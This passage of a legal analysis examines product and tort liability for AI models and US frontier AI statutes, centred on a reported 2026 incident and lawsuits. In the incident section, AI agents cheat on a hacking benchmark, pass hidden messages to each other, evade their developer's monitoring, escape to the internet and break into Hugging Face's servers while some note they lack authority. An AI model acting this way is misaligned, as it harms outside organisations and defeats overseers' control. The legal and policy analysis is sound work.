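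Hosting a model also extends the developer's responsibility. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that a defect probably arose after supply, but not if the cause was software or a missing safety update within its control. A developer that hosts its model can change it every day, so it has to keep the model safe after supply. An open-weight developer has a better chance of showing that a later defect was outside its control, especially if someone else altered the model. A person who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it becomes liable as its manufacturer.

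Contracts cannot limit any of these rights, and a developer's liability is not reduced when a third party, such as a hacker, also contributed to the harm. But only people can claim, not companies, and only for certain kinds of damage. These include death, injury and medically recognised psychological harm, but not damage to property or data used only for work.

### Investigational drugs

Drug law, unlike the Restatement and the EU directive, has a general scheme for products that only a few people try before launch. In the United States, a company that wants to test a new drug on people must first apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has 30 days to object. The first trials usually have 20 to 80 participants, the next up to several hundred, and the last several hundred to several thousand. The FDA can halt a trial at any stage.

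An ethics committee must approve each trial and keep reviewing it. Participants must give informed consent, and the consent form can't ask them to give up legal rights or release the company from liability for negligence. If the drug is suspected of causing an unexpected death or life-threatening reaction, the company must tell the FDA within seven days. For other serious unexpected reactions it has 15 days, and it must also warn the other researchers testing the drug. After approval, the company has 15 days to report even a death, so the deadline is shorter during trials, when fewer people are taking the drug.

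Limiting how many people are exposed to a new product is not enough if they are all exposed before its effects can be seen. In a 2006 trial in London, doctors gave six healthy volunteers a new antibody called TGN1412 within little more than an hour, and all six suffered organ failure. If the doctors had waited to see how the first volunteer reacted, they could have spared the other five. A staged release of an AI model has the same weakness if the developer widens access before it has had time to learn of any harm.

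Drug law gives injured people weaker claims to compensation. An older version of the Restatement relaxes strict liability for experimental drugs that come with proper warnings, because their safety is still uncertain. Federal rules require the company to tell participants whether compensation is available for injuries, but not to pay it. The company faces lighter liability but has much heavier duties to prevent and report harm. Under the Texas tyre ruling, an AI developer could get the lighter liability for a research-only release without accepting any of those duties.

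Consent would also protect fewer people in AI testing than in drug trials. When a trial drug causes harm, it usually harms the volunteer who took it, but a model that escapes a test may harm someone who has never heard of it.

### A burst tank and two injured people

Suppose a model has a flaw that makes it confuse two units of pressure. A tester lets it control a compressor, the tank bursts, and the blast injures the tester and a courier delivering a parcel. The table is based on the assumptions that American courts treat the model as a product, that the flaw is a defect and that the EU directive is in force.

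| Access tier | Tester's strict liability claim in the US | Courier's strict liability claim in the US | Claims under the EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | No, but the tester can usually get workers' compensation | No, because the developer supplied nothing | Possible if the developer was using the model commercially |
| Research-only release | Doubtful if the supply was purely for testing | Doubtful for the same reason | Depends on whether the supply was commercial |
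| Restricted release | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Staged release | Yes, from the first commercial stage | Yes, from the first commercial stage | Yes, from the first commercial stage in the EU |
| Public hosted release | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Open-weight release | Yes, if the release served a business purpose | Yes, if the release served a business purpose | Yes, unless the free open-source exemption applies |

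In a restricted release, the tester probably works for the customer. The tester never signed the customer's contract with the developer and so isn't bound by it. If the developer had warned the customer about the flaw and reasonably expected the customer to tell its staff, the tester could lose a claim for failure to warn but could still argue that the design was defective. The courier could make the same argument and, as a bystander, would not have been helped by a warning to the customer.

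In a public release, the tester may be a subscriber who ignored clear instructions to keep the model away from machinery. A court could reduce the tester's compensation for that, but not the courier's. In an open-weight release, the tester may have retrained the model. If the retraining introduced the flaw, the original developer has a good defence, and the courier may have to sue the tester.

A staged release gives the developer a chance to fix the defect after the first accident. If it widens access without fixing it and a second tank bursts, the developer can't plausibly claim that the defect was impossible to discover.

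## Liability for harm done by unreleased models

Product liability usually requires that a product was supplied, so it offers little to people harmed by an unreleased model. Negligence, public nuisance and a rule about abnormally dangerous activities do not require a release, because they depend on what the developer did and what happened as a result. Laws against hacking and misleading the public may also apply. Two lawsuits are now testing some of these claims, both over a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little human direction) broke out of an internal test and hacked another company, Hugging Face.

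### Negligence

A claimant must prove that the developer owed a duty of care, that it was careless, that its carelessness caused the harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm. The duty is rarely hard to establish. California requires everyone to take ordinary care not to injure others, so a company that tests a model on its own servers owes strangers the same duty as a company that tests rocket engines on its own land.

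Judge Hand's formula for carelessness can favour the claimant, because isolating a test computer may cost far less than the harm it would prevent. A developer might answer that its competitors test the same way. Hand rejected a similar answer in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), after two barges sank in a storm. He held the tugs' owners responsible for not equipping the tugs with working radios, which would have picked up the storm warnings, even though most of the industry did without them.

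The kind of harm is a bigger obstacle. When a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of people from their homes, local businesses sued over lost customers. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court held that the businesses could not recover purely financial losses in negligence. Most victims of hacking lose money, time or confidential information. They could argue that deleting or altering data damages property, but courts disagree on whether it does.

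Evidence is also harder to get than in a case about a public chatbot, where the user has a record of the conversation. A stranger harmed by an internal test depends on the developer's records and may not know whose model was responsible.

### Abnormally dangerous activities

A few activities are so dangerous that anyone who carries them out must pay for the harm they cause, even if they were careful. The rule goes back to *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), an English case in which water from a mill owner's new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. California's Supreme Court applied a similar rule in *Luthringer v. Moore* (1948), after an exterminator's cyanide gas seeped from a basement into a pharmacy and poisoned a man working there.

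Under the American Law Institute's current version, the activity must create a highly significant and foreseeable risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. Few companies test agents that can hack on their own, so a claimant could probably show that such testing is not in common use.

The first condition is much harder to meet. Physical harm means injury or property damage, which again excludes most losses from hacking. The claimant must also show that care would not have been enough. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a federal appeals court refused to apply strict liability to a company that had shipped a toxic chemical by rail, because careful handling could have prevented the leak. So proving that ordinary isolation would have contained a model strengthens a negligence claim but weakens a strict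 liability claim.

### Public nuisance

In California, a public nuisance is something that harms health, obstructs the use of property or otherwise interferes with ordinary life for a whole community or a considerable number of people. The interference must be substantial and unreasonable. Public officials can ask a court to make the defendant remove the hazard, which lawyers call abatement. A private claimant must have suffered an injury different from everyone else's.

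States have brought public nuisance claims against manufacturers, with mixed results. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies responsible for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, partly because the company had no control over the drugs after selling them. A developer that keeps its model in-house can't make that argument, so restricting access may weaken its defence.

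A state would have difficulty showing harm to the community, because a break-in at one company mainly affects that company and its customers. The state would have to argue that the developer's testing endangers many other people too. A developer that has since made its tests safer can also argue that there is nothing left to abate.

### Hacking laws

The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it. A victim can usually sue after losing at least $5,000 within a year, including the cost of investigating the intrusion. But the act excludes claims for negligently designed software, and a developer could argue that this exclusion covers an escaped agent.

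California's version, Penal Code § 502, applies to anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer system or causes someone else to. The owner of the computer or the data can sue for compensation.

Both laws require that a person knew what they were doing. Someone who breaks into a server normally meets that condition, but a developer may have intended only to run a test. Carelessness is not enough, so the claimant must show that someone at the company knew what the AI agents would do, or persuade a court that the agents' own "knowledge" counts as the company's. The law often treats an employer as knowing what its employees know, but American law has generally treated software as a tool, not a legal agent.

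### Misleading the public about testing

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A claimant can show that a practice is unlawful by showing that it violates another statute, such as § 502. A practice is fraudulent if members of the public are likely to be misled, even if the business didn't intend to deceive them.

A company can therefore break this law by misdescribing how it tests a model that it never releases. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court let a claim proceed over Nike's public statements about working conditions in the factories that made its shoes. Those statements could influence customers even though they described how Nike made its products rather than the products themselves. An AI company's promise that it tests its models in secure surroundings could also influence customers.

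Vague assurances are hard to prove false, so a claimant needs a specific statement and evidence of what the company was actually doing. Private claimants must also have lost money or property. They can obtain an injunction or get their money back, but they can't get damages. The state's attorney general doesn't have to show a loss and can seek civil penalties.

### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a platform on which developers share models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack with reduced safeguards, partly to decide what safeguards they would need before release. The model mainly responsible for the incident was a research model for internal use only, comparable in scale to GPT‑5.6 Sol.

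The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, each requiring an agent to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. They include 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI later found that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident.

The agents were not supposed to talk to each other or reach the internet. But during training in May, agents began leaving messages in an internal service that supplied them with software, and they found a way to use it to get online. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May. The people who dealt with an outage of the same service on 5 July didn't realise what the agents had been doing. Their repair happened to erase the messages, and OpenAI resumed the tests. By 8 July the agents had found new ways to exchange messages and get online.

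Agents that were stuck on their tasks then looked for answers on other companies' systems. On 10 July they found Hugging Face login credentials that users had left exposed on the internet, and over the next two days they took control of some of its servers. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the hidden channel and about 700 took part in the attack. The attack lasted roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026).

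The break-in did not improve the agents' scores. Most had already obtained the correct answer by cheating, but they wrongly believed that the grading software would also check how they had found it. Some wrote in their reasoning that they were attacking an outside company and probably had no authority to do so.

OpenAI and California's attorney general disagree about how the company learned of the intrusion, which Hugging Face announced on 16 July. OpenAI writes that its own monitoring flagged unusual activity on 19 July, and that its investigators connected this to Hugging Face the next day and then notified Hugging Face. The attorney general alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, it learned of the problem only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI's records should settle this, and a court might look more favorably on a developer that detected the problem itself. Even on OpenAI's version, its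 monitoring flagged the activity eight days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. By then the agents had also spent days breaking into OpenAI's own research systems.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into the systems of three outside organisations during testing. The disclosure supports OpenAI's argument that the problem isn't unique to OpenAI, though under *The T.J. Hooper* a whole industry can be negligent. The European Commission has since questioned both companies.

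### What Hugging Face could claim

Hugging Face has the most obvious claim but hasn't sued. To argue negligence, it could point out that OpenAI staff had seen agents get online in May and that OpenAI restarted the tests after the July outage without understanding its cause. OpenAI might reply that exposed credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's software contributed to the break-in. In California, that would reduce the compensation but not defeat the claim. Hugging Face's main difficulty would be showing that it had lost more than money.

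A claim based on abnormally dangerous activity looks weaker. Nobody has reported physical harm, and OpenAI attributes the danger to agents that lack "sufficient safeguards", which suggests that better safeguards would have worked. The hacking laws fit the facts better, because they let a victim recover the cost of responding, but Hugging Face would have to prove knowledge or intent.

### The LASST suit

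On 29 September, the New York non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), working with the law firm Gerstein Harrow, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. LASST alleges that OpenAI violated § 502 by causing access to Hugging Face's computers, taking or using data from them, and introducing a "computer contaminant". LASST owns none of those computers, so it brings the claim through the Unfair Competition Law. It also alleges that OpenAI acts unfairly by leaving others to bear the consequences of its unsafe decisions.

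LASST must therefore show that it lost money or property itself. LASST says its staff diverted "dozens of hours of work" to brief regulators and others about the incident, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) supports this argument. In that case, the California Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue an insurer because the association's staff had spent time responding to the insurer's policy. Time spent preparing the lawsuit doesn't count, so LASST will have to keep its briefings separate from its legal work.

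LASST also has to answer the argument that the agents, not OpenAI, did the hacking. It relies on Civil Code § 1714.46, in force since 1 January 2026, which applies to any defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system alleged to have harmed the plaintiff. Such a defendant cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The wording doesn't mention release or supply, so it covers a model that only its developer uses.

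The section removes one defence and leaves others, including arguments that the harm was unforeseeable or had another cause. LASST must still prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. OpenAI could also argue that the section doesn't apply because the agents harmed Hugging Face, not LASST, which merely chose to spend time on the consequences.

LASST alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* describes the claim as alleging that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control. The company's admission about late May only partly helps LASST, because staff who saw agents getting online did not necessarily know that agents would break into another company six weeks later. Wilful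 blindness normally means suspecting the truth and deliberately avoiding confirmation, but according to OpenAI's account, its teams failed to connect what they knew.

LASST wants an injunction, not damages. One requested order would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing computers without authorisation, either directly or through its agents. Such access is already illegal, but disobeying a court order would add penalties for contempt. The order might do little about an escape that nobody at OpenAI had noticed, so preventing one would depend largely on the broader ban LASST seeks on unfair practices that threaten serious public harm.

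OpenAI called the incident serious but the lawsuit "completely without merit".

### The Attorney General's suit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued in the same court on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* pleads public nuisance and unfair competition. He therefore does not have to prove the two hardest parts of LASST's case, which are that the state lost money and that OpenAI knew its agents would attack Hugging Face.

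Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". He says OpenAI protects its public models with safeguards but deliberately leaves them off or removes them in training and experiments. He also says it used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. OpenAI can defend the missing safeguards, because testers can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to. But testing without safeguards makes isolation and monitoring more important, and both failed in July.

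Bonta relies on other incidents to show that the danger extends beyond Hugging Face to the wider public. He alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had made only 27 incidents public. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists targets including the software repository RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. OpenAI has also warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems, and the state says some agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses.

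In the unfair competition claim, Bonta alleges that OpenAI promised people robust monitoring and secure test environments while failing to follow its own policies. These promises are specific enough for a court to compare with the company's records. He also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted documents.

The state wants OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, give up any profits from them and pay $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total only $400,000. But courts can also count misleading statements as violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each deceptive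 communication. If a court counted violations that way here, OpenAI's penalties would depend on how widely it advertised its safety practices, even though no customer ever used the research model.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) quotes him describing "an extensive and transparent effort" since July, including technical and independent reports and stronger safeguards. OpenAI could cite these measures to argue that an injunction is unnecessary, but they don't rebut the claim that its earlier statements were misleading.

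No court has yet ruled on any of the points in this table.

| Point | Who alleges it | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|
| Agents broke into Hugging Face during tests with reduced safeguards | LASST and the state | Admits it |
| OpenAI had warning signs beforehand | LASST and the state | Admits that a team saw some in late May, but says the people handling the July outage did not understand them |
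| OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face | The state | Credits its own security alert |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times | The state, citing what OpenAI told it | Has made 27 incidents public, by the state's count |
| OpenAI knowingly caused the break-in | LASST | Calls the suit meritless |
| OpenAI misled the public, and its testing is a public nuisance | The state | Says the suit singles it out, and points to its reports and new safeguards |

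### What a ruling would settle

The first rulings will probably come before trial, when the judge must assume the allegations are true. A trial judge's decision wouldn't bind other courts. Such a ruling could still influence how developers run their tests, because there are few cases on unreleased models.

LASST could lose only because it was the wrong claimant. That ruling would leave open the question of internal use, and Hugging Face could still bring the hacking claim itself. A ruling that OpenAI lacked the necessary knowledge would matter more, because California's hacking law would then not cover a developer that failed to notice its agents escaping. The developers that monitored their tests least closely would be the safest from liability under that law. Victims would have to rely on negligence law, which limits recovery for financial losses.

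If LASST won because of what OpenAI's staff saw in May, a developer that noticed one escape and kept testing would risk liability for whatever its agents did next. Most developers would probably pause after an escape until they understood it, which OpenAI did not do in July.

A win for the state on public nuisance would have the widest effect. It would establish that a company can owe the general public a duty in how it tests a model, even if it never offers the model to anyone. A judge could then order specific precautions. Florida's attorney general has already asked a court there to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight. If the nuisance claim failed because the harm to the community was too small, another state could bring a similar claim after an escape that shut down hospitals or a power grid.

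The state could also win only on its claims about misleading statements. OpenAI would then have to describe its tests accurately, but the ruling wouldn't require it to make the tests safer. The ruling would also create little legal risk for a competitor that had never promised the public anything.

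## United States frontier AI laws: what counts as deployment

In the Hugging Face suits, courts must apply older law to a model that nobody released. California and New York have also passed statutes for the most powerful models, and a bill in Congress would add a federal one. All three define "deploy" and attach some duties to it. A developer that shares a model with a few vetted companies has deployed it under each definition. But many duties begin before deployment, and some apply to a model that never leaves the company.

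### Whom SB 53 covers

California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the act in a database of AI laws, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model and has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train it. The total includes later fine-tuning, so a model can cross the threshold after its first training run.

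A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large developers owe most of the duties, and the act's fines, of up to $1 million per violation, apply only to them. Only the state's attorney general can sue for these fines. A smaller company with a very powerful model must still publish a transparency report and report serious incidents, but the act sets no fine for failing to.

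### The definition of "deploy"

Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Giving a single vetted customer access counts as deployment, whether or not the developer charges for it. California's training data law, AB 2013, applies only to systems meant for members of the public, but SB 53 has no such limit.

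The main exception is for access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". It clearly covers a specialist firm that tests whether a model can help make weapons, but it doesn't clearly cover research in general. Releasing a model to biologists only for research, such as studying proteins, would probably count as deployment because the main purpose wouldn't be to develop or evaluate the model.

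The act doesn't specify whose purpose matters when the developer and the recipient want different things. Anthropic's Glasswing partners used Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own software, while Anthropic could learn from how the model performed. Finding flaws looks like the primary purpose, especially since the partners would eventually have to pay. An unpaid trial in which customers mainly report the model's mistakes would be harder to classify.

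It's also unclear whether a subsidiary is a third party. The act defines "affiliate" but uses the term only to add up revenue. A developer could therefore argue that sharing a model within its corporate group is internal use.

A model supplied only to a federal agency would count as deployed. But the act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so a secrecy clause in a defence contract could prevent the developer from publishing a report.

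### What starts each duty

| Duty under SB 53 | What starts it | Who owes it | Who benefits or receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Being a large frontier developer | Large developers | The public |
| Publish a transparency report | Deploying a new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | The public |
| Send summaries of internal-use risk | Assessing the catastrophic risk from internal use | Large developers | California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
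| Report critical safety incidents | Discovering an incident | All frontier developers | The same office within 15 days, or another suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Protect whistleblowers | Employing people who manage the risk of such incidents | All frontier developers | Those employees |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Making a statement | All frontier developers | Anyone who relies on it |

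Only the transparency report depends on deployment. The other duties are based on catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control. The risk can come from developing, storing or using the model as well as from deploying it.

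The safety framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased weights and manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. It must also explain how the developer reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". Each developer chooses its own risk thresholds, as the act doesn't set a level at which it must stop, and the state can fine it for breaking its own rules. A developer can lower its chance of a fine by promising little, but its framework must still cover every required topic.

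Transparency reports contain basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and any general restrictions. Large developers also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A system card can serve as the report. The developer may redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If it does, it must describe the kind of material it removed, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

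Under California's narrow definition of a critical safety incident, theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. A developer could therefore lose its most dangerous weights and not have to report it to the state until somebody was hurt, whereas a laboratory under the select agent rules must report a missing vial immediately.

Harm caused when a catastrophic risk materializes also counts. The remaining category, which requires no harm, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

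This category matters most for the Hugging Face attack, since nobody has reported injuries or anything near $1 billion in damage. The wording leaves room for both the state's reading and OpenAI's. The state could argue that the agents used hidden messages to evade OpenAI's controls, and that the exception doesn't apply because the test measured hacking, not deception. OpenAI could reply that using an unguarded service isn't deception, or that the episode didn't show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

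SB 53's whistleblower rules protect employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues if they reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who reports through it monthly updates. Employees without these safety responsibilities would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

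### From staff to the public

Suppose a large developer gives a new model first to its staff, then to ten outside evaluators, then to 50 vetted companies and finally to everyone.

When only a developer's staff have access to a model, the public may not know it exists, but the developer must still follow its published framework and tell the state about any assessment of the risks from internal use.

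Giving ten evaluators access to a model doesn't count as deployment, as long as their main job is to evaluate it. But the evaluators are outsiders, so their access may not count as internal use either. If one of them leaked a dangerous answer, the developer might not have disclosed that risk in either a transparency report or a summary to the state. If an evaluator went on to use the model for ordinary paid work, that would probably count as deployment.

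The developer must publish the transparency report by the time the first of the 50 companies gets access, even though almost nobody can use the model.

SB 53 was already in force in April 2026, so Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview may not have been entirely voluntary. If Anthropic used more than 10²⁶ operations to train the model, the act required it to publish a transparency report when it shared the model with about 50 organisations. The card may have contained more than the act required, and the act did not require Anthropic to limit access to those organisations.

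Opening the model to everyone may not require another report. The duty applies to a new model or a substantially modified one, and a model that 50 companies have used for two months is arguably neither. The developer must explain in its framework how it decides when a modification is substantial. A company that added filters for the public, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, might or might not count them as a substantial modification.

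A developer can therefore publish the report when access grows from ten users to 50 companies and not update it when access grows to millions of people. The ban on misleading statements may partly fill this gap, because a risk summary that relied on customers being vetted could mislead readers if it is left unchanged after a public launch.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley, reports that the governor signed the original act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026. The amendment brought the act closer to California's law. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, it adopted California's $500 million revenue test for large developers and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first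 violation and $3 million for later ones.

The amended text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines "deploy" the same way SB 53 does, including the exception for developing or evaluating a model. The four stages of release therefore have the same status in both states. Most differences between the two laws concern what a developer owes before release.

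A large developer must file a disclosure statement with New York's Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. It must renew the statement at least every two years and pay a share of the cost of administering the law. The department can fine a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file. Of the two states' rules, this one is closest to the registration rule for dangerous pathogens, because the duty begins with development. But the developer has to give only its owners, addresses and contacts, and need not name its models as a laboratory must list the agents it holds.

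New York's RAISE Act requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours, while California's SB 53 allows 15 days. The 72 hours can start as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, even if it isn't certain. Both laws require summaries of internal-use risk every three months by default, but SB 53 lets the developer specify another reasonable schedule, while the RAISE Act requires the regulator to agree to any change. Unlike SB 53, the RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, and it exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York when they are doing academic research on AI models.

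The act covers models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes it more narrowly, as covering developers that make their models available there. The statute's wording would already cover a company that trained an unreleased model in a Manhattan office. If a company did all its work in California, it might have no obligations under the act until it had a customer in New York. A release like Glasswing could meet that condition immediately, because one of the partners, JPMorganChase, has its headquarters in New York.

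Customers don't take on these duties. As Davis Wright Tremaine explains, a company that only uses, hosts or builds applications on someone else's model is not a frontier developer.

### The proposed federal act

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares it with the state laws. The bill would make developers take part in an evaluation programme run by the Department of Energy, which could request their code, training data and model weights. The two states ask for summaries, so the federal government could learn far more about a model than the states can.

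The federal bill covers anyone developing an advanced system "for use in interstate or foreign commerce". Kwon and Casper think this arguably includes a model that a company uses only to automate its own research. Deployment means releasing the model or providing access to it "outside the custody of the developer", and the bill forbids developers from deploying a model if they aren't complying with the programme. The wording they quote has no exception for evaluators, so giving ten outside testers access might count as deployment under the bill but not under the state laws.

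| Who has the model | SB 53 | RAISE Act, from 2027 | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Not deployed, but the framework, summaries, incident reports and whistleblower rules apply | Not deployed, but the framework, summaries, incident reports and registration apply if the model has a link to New York | Not deployed, but the developer may have to hand over material on request |
| Ten evaluators | Not deployed if evaluation is the main purpose | Same | Probably deployed |
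| 50 vetted companies | Deployed, so a transparency report is due | Same | Deployed, and lawful only if the developer complies with the programme |
| The public | Deployed, with a new report due only for a new or substantially modified model | Same | Same as for 50 companies |

The ban on deployment would be a strong reason to cooperate for a company that wants to sell its model, but not for one that plans to keep the model to itself.

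### Whether federal law has displaced the state laws

A valid federal law can override a state law, and SB 53 expressly provides that it does not apply where that happens. No federal law has overridden it yet. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order aimed at state AI rules. O'Brien and Miller reported that it directed officials to list problematic rules for the Attorney General to challenge, and that states with such rules could lose broadband funding. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, but a court could strike one down in response to a challenge.

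The White House has also asked for legislation. Its plan, described in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), would override state AI laws, but it was still a proposal in July. *The Great American AI Act*, from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, is a discussion draft. On 30 September, Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* described Congress as at an impasse, with state legislatures stepping in. The June 2026 executive order doesn't replace the state laws either, because its review process is voluntary.

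Under both state laws, regulators can let developers meet the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent or stricter federal standard, including one set by a guidance document. New York would still require copies of the reports.

### Testing Kwon and Casper's three gaps

Kwon and Casper identify three weaknesses in how these laws treat internal systems: unclear scope, checks that can't keep up with a changing model, and regulators' lack of information.

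They object that neither state defines "extensive" internal use, which they treat as the threshold for regulatory duties. The definition is missing, but the word appears only in the clause about reviewing risk assessments before a company deploys a model or uses it extensively. The summaries and incident reports cover internal use on any scale.

A more serious problem is that neither act defines "internal use". Both list development and use separately when they define catastrophic risk. A developer could therefore argue that testing is part of development rather than use, and leave the risks of a test like OpenAI's out of its summaries. The state could answer that the framework's section on internal use must cover models that circumvent oversight, and a model can easily do that during a test.

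The texts of the laws better support their concern about timing. They imagine a company that assesses a model in January, then trains it further every day and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March the model may be far more capable, but the company may have judged each change too small to report. The reporting gap may be wider than this example suggests. A developer must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of internal-use risk, so if it made no new assessment in February, it may have nothing new to send.

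Some duties apply continuously. The developer must follow its framework and report incidents whenever it discovers them. The developer chooses whether its framework promises a new assessment after every major gain in ability, but if it does, California could fine the developer for skipping one.

The third weakness is that regulators can't ask about a system they don't know exists. California has no register of developers, and New York's register won't list their models. Neither act gives the regulator a way to check a summary against the test results. For now, finding unreleased models is probably a bigger problem than finding their developers, since few companies have both the computing power and the revenue to qualify as large developers, and most of them are well known.

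The Hugging Face case supports Kwon and Casper on this point. The attorney general says OpenAI told his office about dozens of incidents it had not made public. He learned of them through an investigation, and a model that caused no visible trouble might never prompt one. In California, whistleblowers can help reveal such incidents. New York's regulator can consider requiring more reports, so it could ask for more detail without a new statute.

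### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that three of the companies had recently disclosed tests in which their models reached outside systems.

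Each company promised four layers of protection. It would use internal controls to monitor its models' abilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) and to stop the models from hacking other systems. An internal team would check those controls, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator would assess them. An independent board committee would receive the reports and make sure the company fixed any problems.

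None of these promises depends on a model's release. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports that the controls apply "during training and deployment", so they should cover a research model like the one involved in the Hugging Face attack. But the accord is addressed to companies that train and deploy frontier models, so it might not cover a laboratory that has never released anything.

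The accord set no dates. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that by the end of the month each company would form its internal team, hire an auditor and publish a timetable for its technical controls. The companies must have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the same date. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

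The audits would go further than SB 53, which requires a developer to describe how it uses outside assessors but doesn't require it to hire any. But the auditors will report to each company's board, and the companies haven't promised to publish the results or send them to a regulator. Auditors could therefore find a serious problem with an unreleased model without California or New York learning of it, unless one of the states' reporting rules covered it.

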